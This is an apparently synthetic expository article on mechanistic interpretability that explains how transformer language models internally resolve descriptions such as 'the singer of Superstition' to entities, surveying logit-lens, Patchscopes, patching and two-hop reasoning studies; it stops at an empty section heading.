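# How language models work out which entity a description refers to

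## Names, descriptions and hidden states

To complete the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a reader needs to know that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was Lula. The sentence contains neither name, so the reader has to identify the singer before recalling who his mother was.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used this sentence as their main example when they asked whether a large language model goes through the same two steps internally. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can write "the singer is Stevie Wonder" and continue from there. If it answers at once, the singer's identity can exist only in the numbers the model computes before answering.

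A model that correctly names Lula as the mother of the singer of "Superstition" may not have formed a hidden state for Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues expect models to combine several routes to a prediction, the shallowest of which is co-occurrence. If "Superstition" and "Lula" appeared together often enough in the training text, a model could link the two directly. To tell whether it did, researchers have to examine its internal computation, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability.

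### Notation

A fact is a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The example uses two facts, (e1, r1, e2) = (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (e2, r2, e3) = (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so r1(e1) = e2. The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" expresses r1(e1), and the whole question expresses r2(r1(e1)).

The phrase is a *descriptive mention* because it identifies a person by his relation to something else, without naming him. "Superstition" is the *anchor entity*, the one the phrase names. Stevie Wonder is the *described entity*. In work on two-step questions, he is also called the *bridge entity* because he connects the two facts. *Resolution* occurs when the model forms an internal state that represents him while processing the phrase.

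The full sentence is a *two-hop question*. Its one-hop counterpart, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", has the same answer but requires the model to recall one fewer fact. Much of the evidence comes from comparing what a model computes on the two.

Treating a relation as a function is a simplification, because a function has exactly one value for each input and more than one person has recorded "Superstition". Yang and colleagues therefore use only facts where the second entity is the only one that fits or the best known.

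### Sense and reference

Philosophers of language separate names from definite descriptions, phrases of the form "the F". Bertrand Russell's analysis, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), breaks "The F is G" into three claims: something is F, at most one thing is F, and whatever is F is G. On this view a description states a condition, and finding out who meets it takes further knowledge. Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but differ in sense. The same is true of "Stevie Wonder" and "the singer of 'Superstition'", so one can ask how much of the sense (a song, and whoever sang it) a model's internal state keeps, and how much of the reference alone.

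Saying that a state "stands for" Stevie Wonder is a claim about its role inside the model. The claim can be true even if the model's vectors don't refer to anything in the outside world. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) denies that they do in models that have only processed text.

### What happens inside a transformer

These language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them. The vector at one token after one layer is a *hidden state*, so a model with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states for each token.

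In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the succession of states at one token the *residual stream* and compare it to a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. That result stays there unless a later layer removes it, and different layers can write to different subspaces of the vector without disturbing one another. The state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" can therefore hold the spelling of the last token, the song title, the fact that the phrase asks for a singer and, if the model has resolved the description, the singer, all at the same time.

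Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens. It gives every token so far a weight, forms a weighted mixture of what it reads from their states, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current token. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then works on the state at a single token, with no access to the others. If h(i, l) is the state at token i after layer l, the scheme that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out comes to this, leaving aside a rescaling step:

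m = h(i, l−1) + Attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = m + MLP(m)

Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which the MLP behaves like a lookup table. On this view, certain patterns in the incoming state activate certain stored vectors, which the MLP adds to the stream. MLP layers are therefore a natural place to look for where a fact, such as who sang a particular song, enters the computation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by an *unembedding matrix* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

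Two consequences of the equations matter for descriptions. The attention term includes tokens 1 to i and nothing later, so a hidden state can reflect only the text up to and including its own token. At the word "singer" the model has not yet processed "Superstition", and no state there can favour Stevie Wonder over any other singer on the strength of the title. The identity can appear only once the title has come in, which is why experimenters usually take their measurements at the last token of the description. (The words "The mother of" come earlier, so they are free to influence the state at that point.)

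The other consequence is that the model may identify the entity too late to use it. Layers run in a fixed order, once each per token, so the model can use Stevie Wonder's identity only in layers after the one where it first appears. If the model doesn't work out that a description refers to him until the last few layers, it has few or no layers left to look up his mother, even if it has stored both facts.

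### Four tools for reading and changing hidden states

A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in the hidden state that is active for one recognisable concept. Individual neurons make poor units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, link this to superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activity as a combination of a few active features from a very large learned set. They then change the strength of a feature to test whether the rest of the computation changes as expected. If the same feature were active at the end of both "Stevie Wonder" and "the singer of 'Superstition'", that would be evidence of a shared representation.

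The *logit lens* takes a state from a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to it directly, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result is a list of the words which that state already favours. Yang and colleagues build their measure of resolution on it. At the last token of the description, they take the log probability of the first token of the described entity's name:

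recall score at layer l = log softmax(W · LayerNorm(h(i, l))), read at the entry for that first token,

where W is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The measure is cheap and needs no extra training, but it is narrow. Any other name that starts with the same token gets the same score, so it cannot tell Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks. It also measures a tendency to produce the name next, and in ordinary prose a name often does follow a description ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder, …").

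Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to put a hidden state into words, partly because the logit lens works badly in early layers. The experimenter runs the original text and saves one hidden state, then runs a second prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", replaces the state at X with the saved one, and lets the model continue. When they applied the method to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the model produced text about Great Britain first, then the Great Depression, and only in later layers Alexander.

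In Patchscopes, the layers after the insertion keep computing, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this can add information the saved state did not hold. This is a particular problem with descriptions. If the saved state contains only the song title and the idea of a singer, the second run might work out who the singer is, and we would learn little about the first run from the output "Stevie Wonder". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related doubt by showing that on some tasks the verbalizing model could have done as well with the original input text alone and no hidden state.

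Researchers use *activation patching* to test cause and effect. They copy a hidden state (or the output of one component) from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. For instance, they could save the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", insert it at the matching place in a sentence about the singer of "Thriller", and see whether the predicted mother changes to Stevie Wonder's. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different metrics and ways of constructing the altered run could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model are important.

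### Three claims of increasing strength

"The model resolves the description" can mean several things, and the tools above do not all test the same one. It helps to separate three claims and ask which of them each experiment tests.

The weakest claim is that an observer can read the name from the description's hidden state. A logit-lens score can support this, given a suitable comparison. Yang and colleagues took descriptions such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and changed either the song or the relation. They then counted how often the original description gave the correct name, here Stevie Wonder, a higher score than the altered one did. This happened in about 70% of cases in their models, compared with the 50% expected if the state carried no information about the name.

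Being able to read information from a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and cite models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how studies from about 2016 to 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in network activations, and they urge caution about drawing conclusions from its presence alone. For the same reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, pairs its logit-lens readings with interventions on the hidden states being read.

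A stronger claim is that the description produces a state similar to the one the name produces. Researchers can test this by running the model on both phrases and comparing the two vectors, for example by the angle between them or by the features they share. This test also needs a baseline, because the states for any two singers will have a lot in common. The description's state has to be closer to the state for "Stevie Wonder" than to the states for similar singers. A perfect match is unlikely, since the two phrases end in different tokens and each state partly reflects its wording.

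The strongest claim is that the model can use one state in place of the other. If the experimenter replaces the name's state with the description's, later layers should still produce Stevie Wonder's mother, and the swap should work equally well when the question asks for his birthplace. Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Damaging the state at the end of the description might well spoil the answer, but so would damaging a state that held only the song title. In a convincing experiment, the experimenter predicts both a specific change in the output, such as one mother's name replacing another's, and what should stay the same. Even then, the result can mislead because later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, and the measured effect then understates how much the model normally relies on the state.

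The similarity of two hidden states does not strictly determine whether one can be substituted for the other. Later layers read a hidden state through linear projections, so they may use only a small part of it. Two vectors could be far apart overall but agree in the part the model uses to look up a person's mother, which would make them interchangeable for that purpose. Nearly identical vectors can also differ in the few directions that matter. Similarity measurements are therefore best treated as suggestive, and the substitution test carries more weight when the two disagree. Substitution that worked in every sentence would not be a sign of success, because in some contexts, such as reports of what somebody wonders or believes, swapping a description for a name changes what the sentence means.

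## How a name comes to stand for an entity inside the model

To compare the model's state for "the singer of 'Superstition'" with its state for "Stevie Wonder", we need to know what the name's state contains and how the model builds it. The tokenizer often splits a name into several pieces, which may carry little information about the person. "Wonder", for instance, is an ordinary word. The model has to combine the pieces into a representation that identifies one individual, then retrieve what it has learned about him.

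### Joining the pieces

Researchers call the combining step *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a model in which certain neurons responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as the tokens "Libert" and "arian". As with descriptions, experimenters usually look for the combined representation at the last token.

The gradual build-up that Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw for "Alexander the Great" also appeared for "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters. Layers 1 to 3 gave descriptions of Wales, layers 4 and 5 gave descriptions of the title with no particular holder, and only layer 6 gave a description of Diana. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that information about a name's individual tokens fades rapidly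 in early layers at the name's last token. They interpret this as a sign that the model treats the whole name as an item in an implicit vocabulary, much larger than the tokenizer's.

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from a study of ordinary words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer keeps whole, and compared the model's state at the end of each split word with its state for the intact word. The model rebuilt "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilt "error" badly from "err" and "or". Both splits end in the same token, so the difference has to come from what attention carries over from the first piece. Copying the attention output of the model's second layer from successful splits into failed ones closed 53% of the gap between them. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying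 the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention passes along a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models. Words split into six pieces took more layers to assemble than words split into two, but still only about a fifth of Llama 2's layers. Their method compares each split word with an intact version, which most full names don't have. Whether the model assembles "Stevie Wonder" in the same way remains untested.

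### Adding facts about the entity

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described the next step in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and much later work starts from their account. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only the prompts the models completed correctly. They applied the logit lens to the last token of the name and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Then they counted how many of those also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

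This share, which Geva and colleagues call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the name's token vectors before any layer had acted on them gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must have supplied most of the related words. They call this process *enrichment*. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

To find the source, the researchers zeroed the output of either the MLP or the attention layers at the name's last token, for ten layers in a row. Zeroing the early MLP layers lowered the attributes rate in GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%. The attributes rate tracks association more than knowledge. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list held "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

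The model then uses the enriched state to answer. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's final position to the name's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Before attention extracted it, the correct answer ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens promoted by the name's state. The state apparently holds many facts at once without ranking the relevant one first. A description's state would have to hold the same facts. If it promoted only the string "Stevie Wonder", later layers could not extract his mother or his birthplace from it.

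The emphasis on early MLP layers does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 models and confirmed the pattern for the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLPs. One of the study's three kinds of intervention did not show this, and the researchers' explanation is that it did not fully suppress attention.

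Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, narrowed the search to single neurons within the MLPs. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the neuron most consistently active at the name's last token across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons lay in the first six layers. Multiplying the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut the model's score on facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score on Trump stayed at 0.996. This kind of test was passed by 131 of the 200 neurons.

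They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the activations of an average entity and switching on a single neuron. For questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was then among its top five 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which makes the result look stronger. The causal evidence was weaker in other model families. The clearest neurons turned up in a Qwen model, where Choe and colleagues found attention more important. The two findings are compatible if attention has to gather the pieces of the name before the neuron can respond.

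The search returned the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of Obama's name. The same happened with variants of "FBI" and with "Paris" in several languages. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons respond to the entity rather than to how its name is spelled. But in their full list, the city of Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. Each pair of names ends in the same word, so some of these neurons may respond partly to that word.

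If the name's state stands for the entity, it should also be useful in questions other than the one that produced it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured how far this is true. For example, replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" in a question about the programming language of SLIB, a piece of software, changes the model's hidden states. They recorded such changes halfway through the layers, added them to the hidden states for a question about SLIB's developer, and checked whether the relative probability of the two possible answers (here Oracle Corporation and Java) moved as it does when the name in that question is replaced directly.

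Compared with predicting no movement, the transferred change removed 45% of the error in a small Qwen model and 49% in a small Llama model. In a Gemma model it removed 22%, and well over half when the input included the start-of-text marker that Gemma normally receives. In the small models without that marker, though, the transfer mostly reproduced a movement common to both questions, such as a general shift towards "Oracle Corporation", and did not reliably reproduce the part specific to each question. So even a name's own effect carries over only partly from one question to another, at least in small models. An imperfect swap between a description and a name would therefore not by itself show that the model had failed to resolve the description.

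### Writing out a name from one hidden state

Geva and colleagues looked for words related to the entity. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) asked instead whether a single state contains enough information for the model to write out the entire name. The logit lens cannot show this because it gives one token at a time, and 87% of the names in their test set had at least two tokens.

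They saved the state at a name's last token, fed it to the same model in place of an ordinary input token, and followed it with a *task vector*, a learned input that takes the place of a written instruction. For each layer l they trained one such vector, θ(l), while leaving the model itself unchanged:

choose θ(l) to maximise the sum of log P(name | h(i, l), θ(l)) over the training names.

The same vector is used for every name, so it can store little about individual names. The information that distinguishes them must come from the saved state and from what is already stored in the model. As with Patchscopes, though, the model may complete part of the name only after the insertion.

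Morand and colleagues tested models from the Pythia and Phi families on names in news text. Given only the saved state and the task vector, the models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and states from the middle layers worked best. As a control, the researchers trained new task vectors to recover random sequences of three tokens from their final token. These recovered at most 9% of the sequences, so the result for names does not reflect a general ability to recall the preceding tokens.

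Under exact match, an answer is wrong even if it names the right entity in a different way, as when Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon". That error is some evidence that the model's internal state represents the entity and not merely its spelling. Other errors suggest that the state sometimes captures the kind of person but not the individual. For example, from the state for "Roberto Mancini", the model produced "Carlo Mazzone", another name from Italian football.

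In a second setting, where Phi-2 could also see the original text, it reproduced 93% of the names, compared with 64% without the text. It could copy the name from the text but still had to find where the name began and ended, and the saved state evidently helped with that. Under the same conditions, it reproduced only 19% of random three-token sequences, even though copying three tokens sounds easier.

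The difference between the settings matters most for rare names. Morand and colleagues grouped the names by length and by how often they occur in the Pile, a large collection of training text. Frequency affected success more than the number of tokens did. For a frequent name, a middle-layer state at the last token was often enough to recover the whole, as if the name were a single vocabulary item. For a rare name, the state often lacked part of the spelling, and the model relied on copying it from the text. A description of a rare entity removes that fallback, since the name is nowhere in the text to copy. (Familiarity as a cause of failed resolution comes up later.)

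The best state to use also depends on the purpose. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover than using the last token's state alone. But averaging worked less well when Morand and colleagues trained a simple linear map from landmarks to their countries, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France. With the last token's state, that map gave the exact country for 74% of the test landmarks after training on only 50 examples. The information needed to spell a name is therefore partly separate from the information needed to recall facts about its bearer, and a test that checks only for the name can miss the information needed for recalling facts.

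No single layer seems to complete the representation. Morand and colleagues found that removing any single attention or MLP block after the first layer had little effect on the final state. Geva and colleagues got their large effect by cancelling ten layers at once. Both results make sense if many layers each add a little and can compensate for one another.

### Several names for one entity, several entities for one name

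Recovering "Stevie Wonder" from the model's internal state for that name does not show that the model treats his other names the same way. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using about 160,000 sentences that mention nearly 7,900 entities. They separated the problem of *ambiguity*, where one name can refer to several entities, from that of *variability*, where one entity has several names.

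They measured ambiguity by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a name's uses that refer to entity i. In their data, "Ohio" meant the state 198 times and the river 12 times, so its entropy is about 0.2 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" was split among the city, the university, a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency, and its entropy is about 1.2. Variability is the number of character edits needed to turn one of an entity's names into another, divided by the length of the longer name and averaged over all pairs of names. For "Shakespeare", "William Shakespeare" and "the Bard", the three pairs score 0.42, 0.64 and 0.79, an average of 0.62.

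The test itself asks whether states for the same entity lie close together. Sakata and colleagues averaged the states of all mentions of each entity to get a centre, then assigned every mention to its nearest centre. *Purity* is the share of the mentions around a centre that belong to the most common entity there. *Inverse purity* is the share of an entity's mentions that end up around its own centre. The F1 score combines the two:

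F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

Suppose a text collection mentions Shakespeare ten times: four times as "Shakespeare", four times as "William Shakespeare" and twice as "the Bard". The numbers here are invented. The table gives scores for Shakespeare's centre only, whereas the study pools purity and inverse purity over all entities.

| Mentions nearest to Shakespeare's centre | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
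|---|---|---|---|
| All ten of his, and no others | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eight of his; both uses of "the Bard" fall nearer to Robert Burns | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| All ten of his, plus ten of Christopher Marlowe | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Only the four uses of "William Shakespeare", plus two of Marlowe and two of Ben Jonson | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

In the second row, the model has failed to connect a nickname with the person it refers to. In the third, it has connected all three names but cannot distinguish Shakespeare from another playwright. The model could make either error with a description.

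Sakata and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3 and Mistral. They scored each model by the area under its curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly its average F1 over easy and hard cases. At each model's best layer, scores ranged from 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguity, and from 0.66 in GPT-2 to a little over 0.8 in the others for variability. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, scored 0.35 on ambiguity and 0.61 on variability. The larger models clearly beat it on both, but GPT-2 was only slightly ahead on variability.

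Scores dropped for the most dissimilar names. Llama-2 7B, for example, scored only 0.5 on the basketball club Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés". This suggests that models may also struggle with descriptions, which usually share no spelling with the name.

In Llama-2 7B, the ambiguity score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 and was 0.88 at the end. The variability score rose from 0.29 to 0.82 at layer 8, then fell to 0.64, so the model's representations of different names for one entity became less similar again in the late layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest this may happen because the model is preparing to predict the next word. Comparing a description with a name only in the last layers could therefore miss a match that existed in earlier layers.

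All these scores come from a 20-dimensional summary of the states. In the full space of 4,096 dimensions the test is nearly useless, because even random vectors score 0.99. Each mention helps to determine its own centre, and with so many dimensions that small contribution is enough to make that centre the nearest one. In 20 dimensions random vectors score 0.01, while Llama-2 7B still scores about 0.9 on the whole collection. Information about identity therefore fits into a small linear subspace, and the separation is clearest about a fifth of the way through the layers. However, the researchers found that subspace with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to pick the directions that best separate the entities. The scores are evidence that such directions exist, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them.

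Sakata and colleagues ran two further experiments on how models use their internal representations of entities. In the first, Llama-2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" with each of an organisation's names. When those names were similar to one another, the most common answer accounted for 71% of completions, compared with 39% when they were dissimilar. The model may also have learned more about one group of organisations than the other, so names alone may not explain the gap. In the second experiment, they inserted the model's internal state for a mention into a prompt asking which of two similar entities it referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time with states from early layers, where guessing would give 50%. But how well an entity's states clustered predicted success only weakly, with a correlation of 0.18.

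### From names to descriptions

The inputs in these studies are names, or fixed phrases that work like names. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) makes this point about Morand and colleagues in *Before the Word*, then compares the states for descriptions and names directly. The closest Morand and colleagues come to a description is one example, "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At the word "Lights", Phi-2's states gave "Paris, the City of Light" in layer 11 and "Paris" in layer 26. But "City of Lights" is a nickname, like "the Bard", and a model can learn a nickname as a unit from repeated use. A description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" may never have appeared in its training text, in which case the model would have to work out the referent from what it has learned about the song.

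Descriptions also cause difficulty because the model assembles a name at its last token, and a description's last token may belong to a different entity. "The singer of 'Superstition'", for example, ends in the title of a song. If enrichment works there as it does for names, the early layers will add facts about "Superstition", and the singer would at first be only one of those facts. The experiments on names don't show whether the model then builds a state containing facts about Stevie Wonder, or how many layers that would take.

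## How the model turns a description into an entity, step by step

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how large pretrained models resolve descriptions. It studied two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the anchor entity is the song "Imagine", the described entity is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono.

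Their results, combined with findings on one-hop questions, suggest this sequence:

| Step | Token | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrich the anchor | "Imagine" | The assembled name | Facts about the song, including its link to John Lennon |
| 2. Take in the relation | "Imagine" | The state at "performer", through attention | The information that the phrase asks for a performer |
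| 3. Extract the related entity | "Imagine" | The song's facts and the relation together | A representation of John Lennon |
| 4. Pass the entity on | "is" | The state at "Imagine", through attention | Information about Lennon, which later layers can use to find Yoko Ono |

The steps can overlap, since attention can reach "performer" from the first layer on. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Biran and colleagues looked for Lennon at both tokens but did not trace how the relation enters the computation. Most of what we know about how it does comes from one-hop questions.

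*Paths Not Taken* (2025) blocked attention from the last token of a one-hop question to either the anchor or the relation words. Performance dropped sharply when the blocked layers were between about 10 and 20, so both kinds of information seem to reach the last token in the middle layers. Each attention layer consists of several *heads*, which run in parallel and have their own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads, which it calls relation heads, get more than ten times as much of their contribution to the answer from the relation words as from the anchor. These heads promote answers that fit the relation, almost regardless of the anchor.

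For "the performer of Imagine", heads of this kind would promote performers in general, while the enriched state of "Imagine" would promote anything connected with the song. Lennon fits both, so adding the two influences might be enough to pick him out. This is an inference, because the relation heads were found working at the end of a one-hop question, not at the end of a description inside a longer question.

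### Finding John Lennon at the end of the description

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from part of the wording. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono. This left about 70,000 to 74,000 questions for each of six models, four from the LLaMA family and two from Pythia.

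They drew two groups from these. The first contains questions where the model correctly answered both the two-hop question and its first step. The second contains questions where it answered each one-hop question correctly but got the two-hop question wrong, so a missing fact cannot explain the error. The groups held between 172 and 656 questions per model.

To find out when Lennon appears, they used Patchscopes. They saved the state at the last token of "Imagine" after each layer and inserted each saved state at the end of a prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then tended to continue the pattern by naming and describing another entity. They tried every layer as the insertion point, sampled three continuations each time, and counted the saved state as containing Lennon if any continuation was about him. They did the same at the last token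 of the question, where they also looked for the answer.

These results are for the questions that the models answered correctly. Each cell gives the share of questions in which the entity appeared and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model | Layers in model | Described entity, end of description | Described entity, last token | Answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
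| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the described entity appears at the end of the description, usually within the first third of the layers, and the answer appears later, at the last token. Even when the models failed, the described entity appeared at the end of the description in 41% to 78% of cases. So the model often seems to identify the described entity (Lennon) but then fail to get from it to the answer (Yoko Ono).

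The percentages are hard to interpret because, for a model with 32 layers, the procedure generates about 3,000 continuations per question and needs only one to succeed. Biran and colleagues don't report how often it would produce some other performer. As always with Patchscopes, the second run may also partly resolve the description, so the layer numbers may show when the state holds enough information to identify Lennon, which could be before the original run has identified him.

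A study using only the logit lens would have placed resolution much later. In early layers, Lennon's name was not among the logit lens's top words, although Patchscopes could already recover him. When Biran and colleagues inserted states from late layers, the described entity usually emerged only if they inserted them after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens.

To test whether the last token needs information from the description, the researchers blocked it from attending to the last token of "Imagine" over seven consecutive layers and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They also checked whether Patchscopes could recover Lennon at the last token, and whether an attention or MLP update there favoured his name above every other word. Either result would be another sign that the information had arrived. At least one of the three signs was present in 78% to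 97% of correct answers, mostly in the middle layers. Because this figure pools three tests, we can't tell from it how often blocking attention made the model answer incorrectly.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) used the logit lens to compare questions that describe an entity with one-hop questions that name it. The described entity built up at the last token in the middle layers, before the answer did. The named entity showed no such peak. This suggests that the buildup is related to resolving the description, rather than happening for any entity a question is about.

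In three of the LLaMA models in the table, however, the answer appears at the last token slightly earlier, on average, than the described entity does. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the order was reversed for any single question. Still, they raise the possibility that the model can favour Yoko Ono at the last token without first forming a recognisable representation of Lennon there.

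### Entities resolved too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures happen because Lennon's identity reaches the last token only after the layers that store the fact about his spouse have run.

They tested this by *back-patching*. They ran the model on the question and saved its state at one token after a late layer. Then they ran the same question again, inserting the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the later layers processed it a second time. The saved state came from the model's own failed attempt, so it added no outside knowledge.

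For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one combination of layers produced the correct answer. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B, using the state at the end of the description. At that token, the successful states tended to come from low layers, around where resolution normally happens, and inserting them in high layers did not work. At the last token, states worked best when taken from upper layers and inserted into lower ones. We would expect both patterns if the model had formed a useful state but had too few suitable layers left to process it.

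The 66% isn't a reliable measure of the share of errors caused by late resolution. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a source layer and an earlier target layer, and a question counts as repaired if any one of them produces the right answer. Mu and Wang (2026) note in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* that the repair works only if one chooses the best pair for each question. Biran and colleagues did not compare back-patching with a similar number of arbitrary disturbances, some of which might also have produced the right answer. Questions that the model had already answered correctly score 100% under the same criterion, so the test can't show how often back-patching does harm.

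The difference in timing between successes and failures is also small. At the end of the description, the described entity appeared later in failures in four of the six models, and more than two layers later only in the two LLaMA 3 models. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching the last token worked slightly more often than back-patching the end of the description. Biran and colleagues suggest that the stages at the last token may fail more often. If so, the model may often resolve the description in time, but the entity becomes usable at the last token too late.

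Later work makes the choice of layers look less arbitrary. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the distance between the two layers fixed at five and found that states from around layers 10 to 12 worked best. Increasing the distance helped at first.

Stronger support comes from editing a model's weights rather than reading its hidden states. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), researchers wrote new facts into a model by changing the weights of a single layer. The edit worked best in an early layer when a question needed the new fact for its first step, and in a late layer when it needed the fact for its second. Since they couldn't know which step a future question would use the fact for, they wrote it into several layers, and accuracy on multi-hop questions nearly doubled. These results are what we would expect if a fact is useful only in layers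 that run after the entity it concerns has become available.

Mu and Wang examined two Ouro models, which run the same stack of layers four times, so a fact stored in an early layer is available again on each pass. Each prompt contained the facts needed to answer a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" Mu and Wang took the attention *queries* at the last token, the vectors used to select information from earlier text, and copied them from the third pass into the first. Among questions that the first pass got wrong and the third got right, this corrected 90% in one model and 97% in the other. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing.

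The experiment used one fixed rule and did not search for the best layers, so the main objection to back-patching doesn't apply. But the result doesn't transfer easily to ordinary models, since queries from deeper layers helped very little in two conventional transformers. On natural questions, the repair was smaller and worked in only one of the Ouro models. The experiment also doesn't show where the model identifies Bob's box.

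### When the relation comes last

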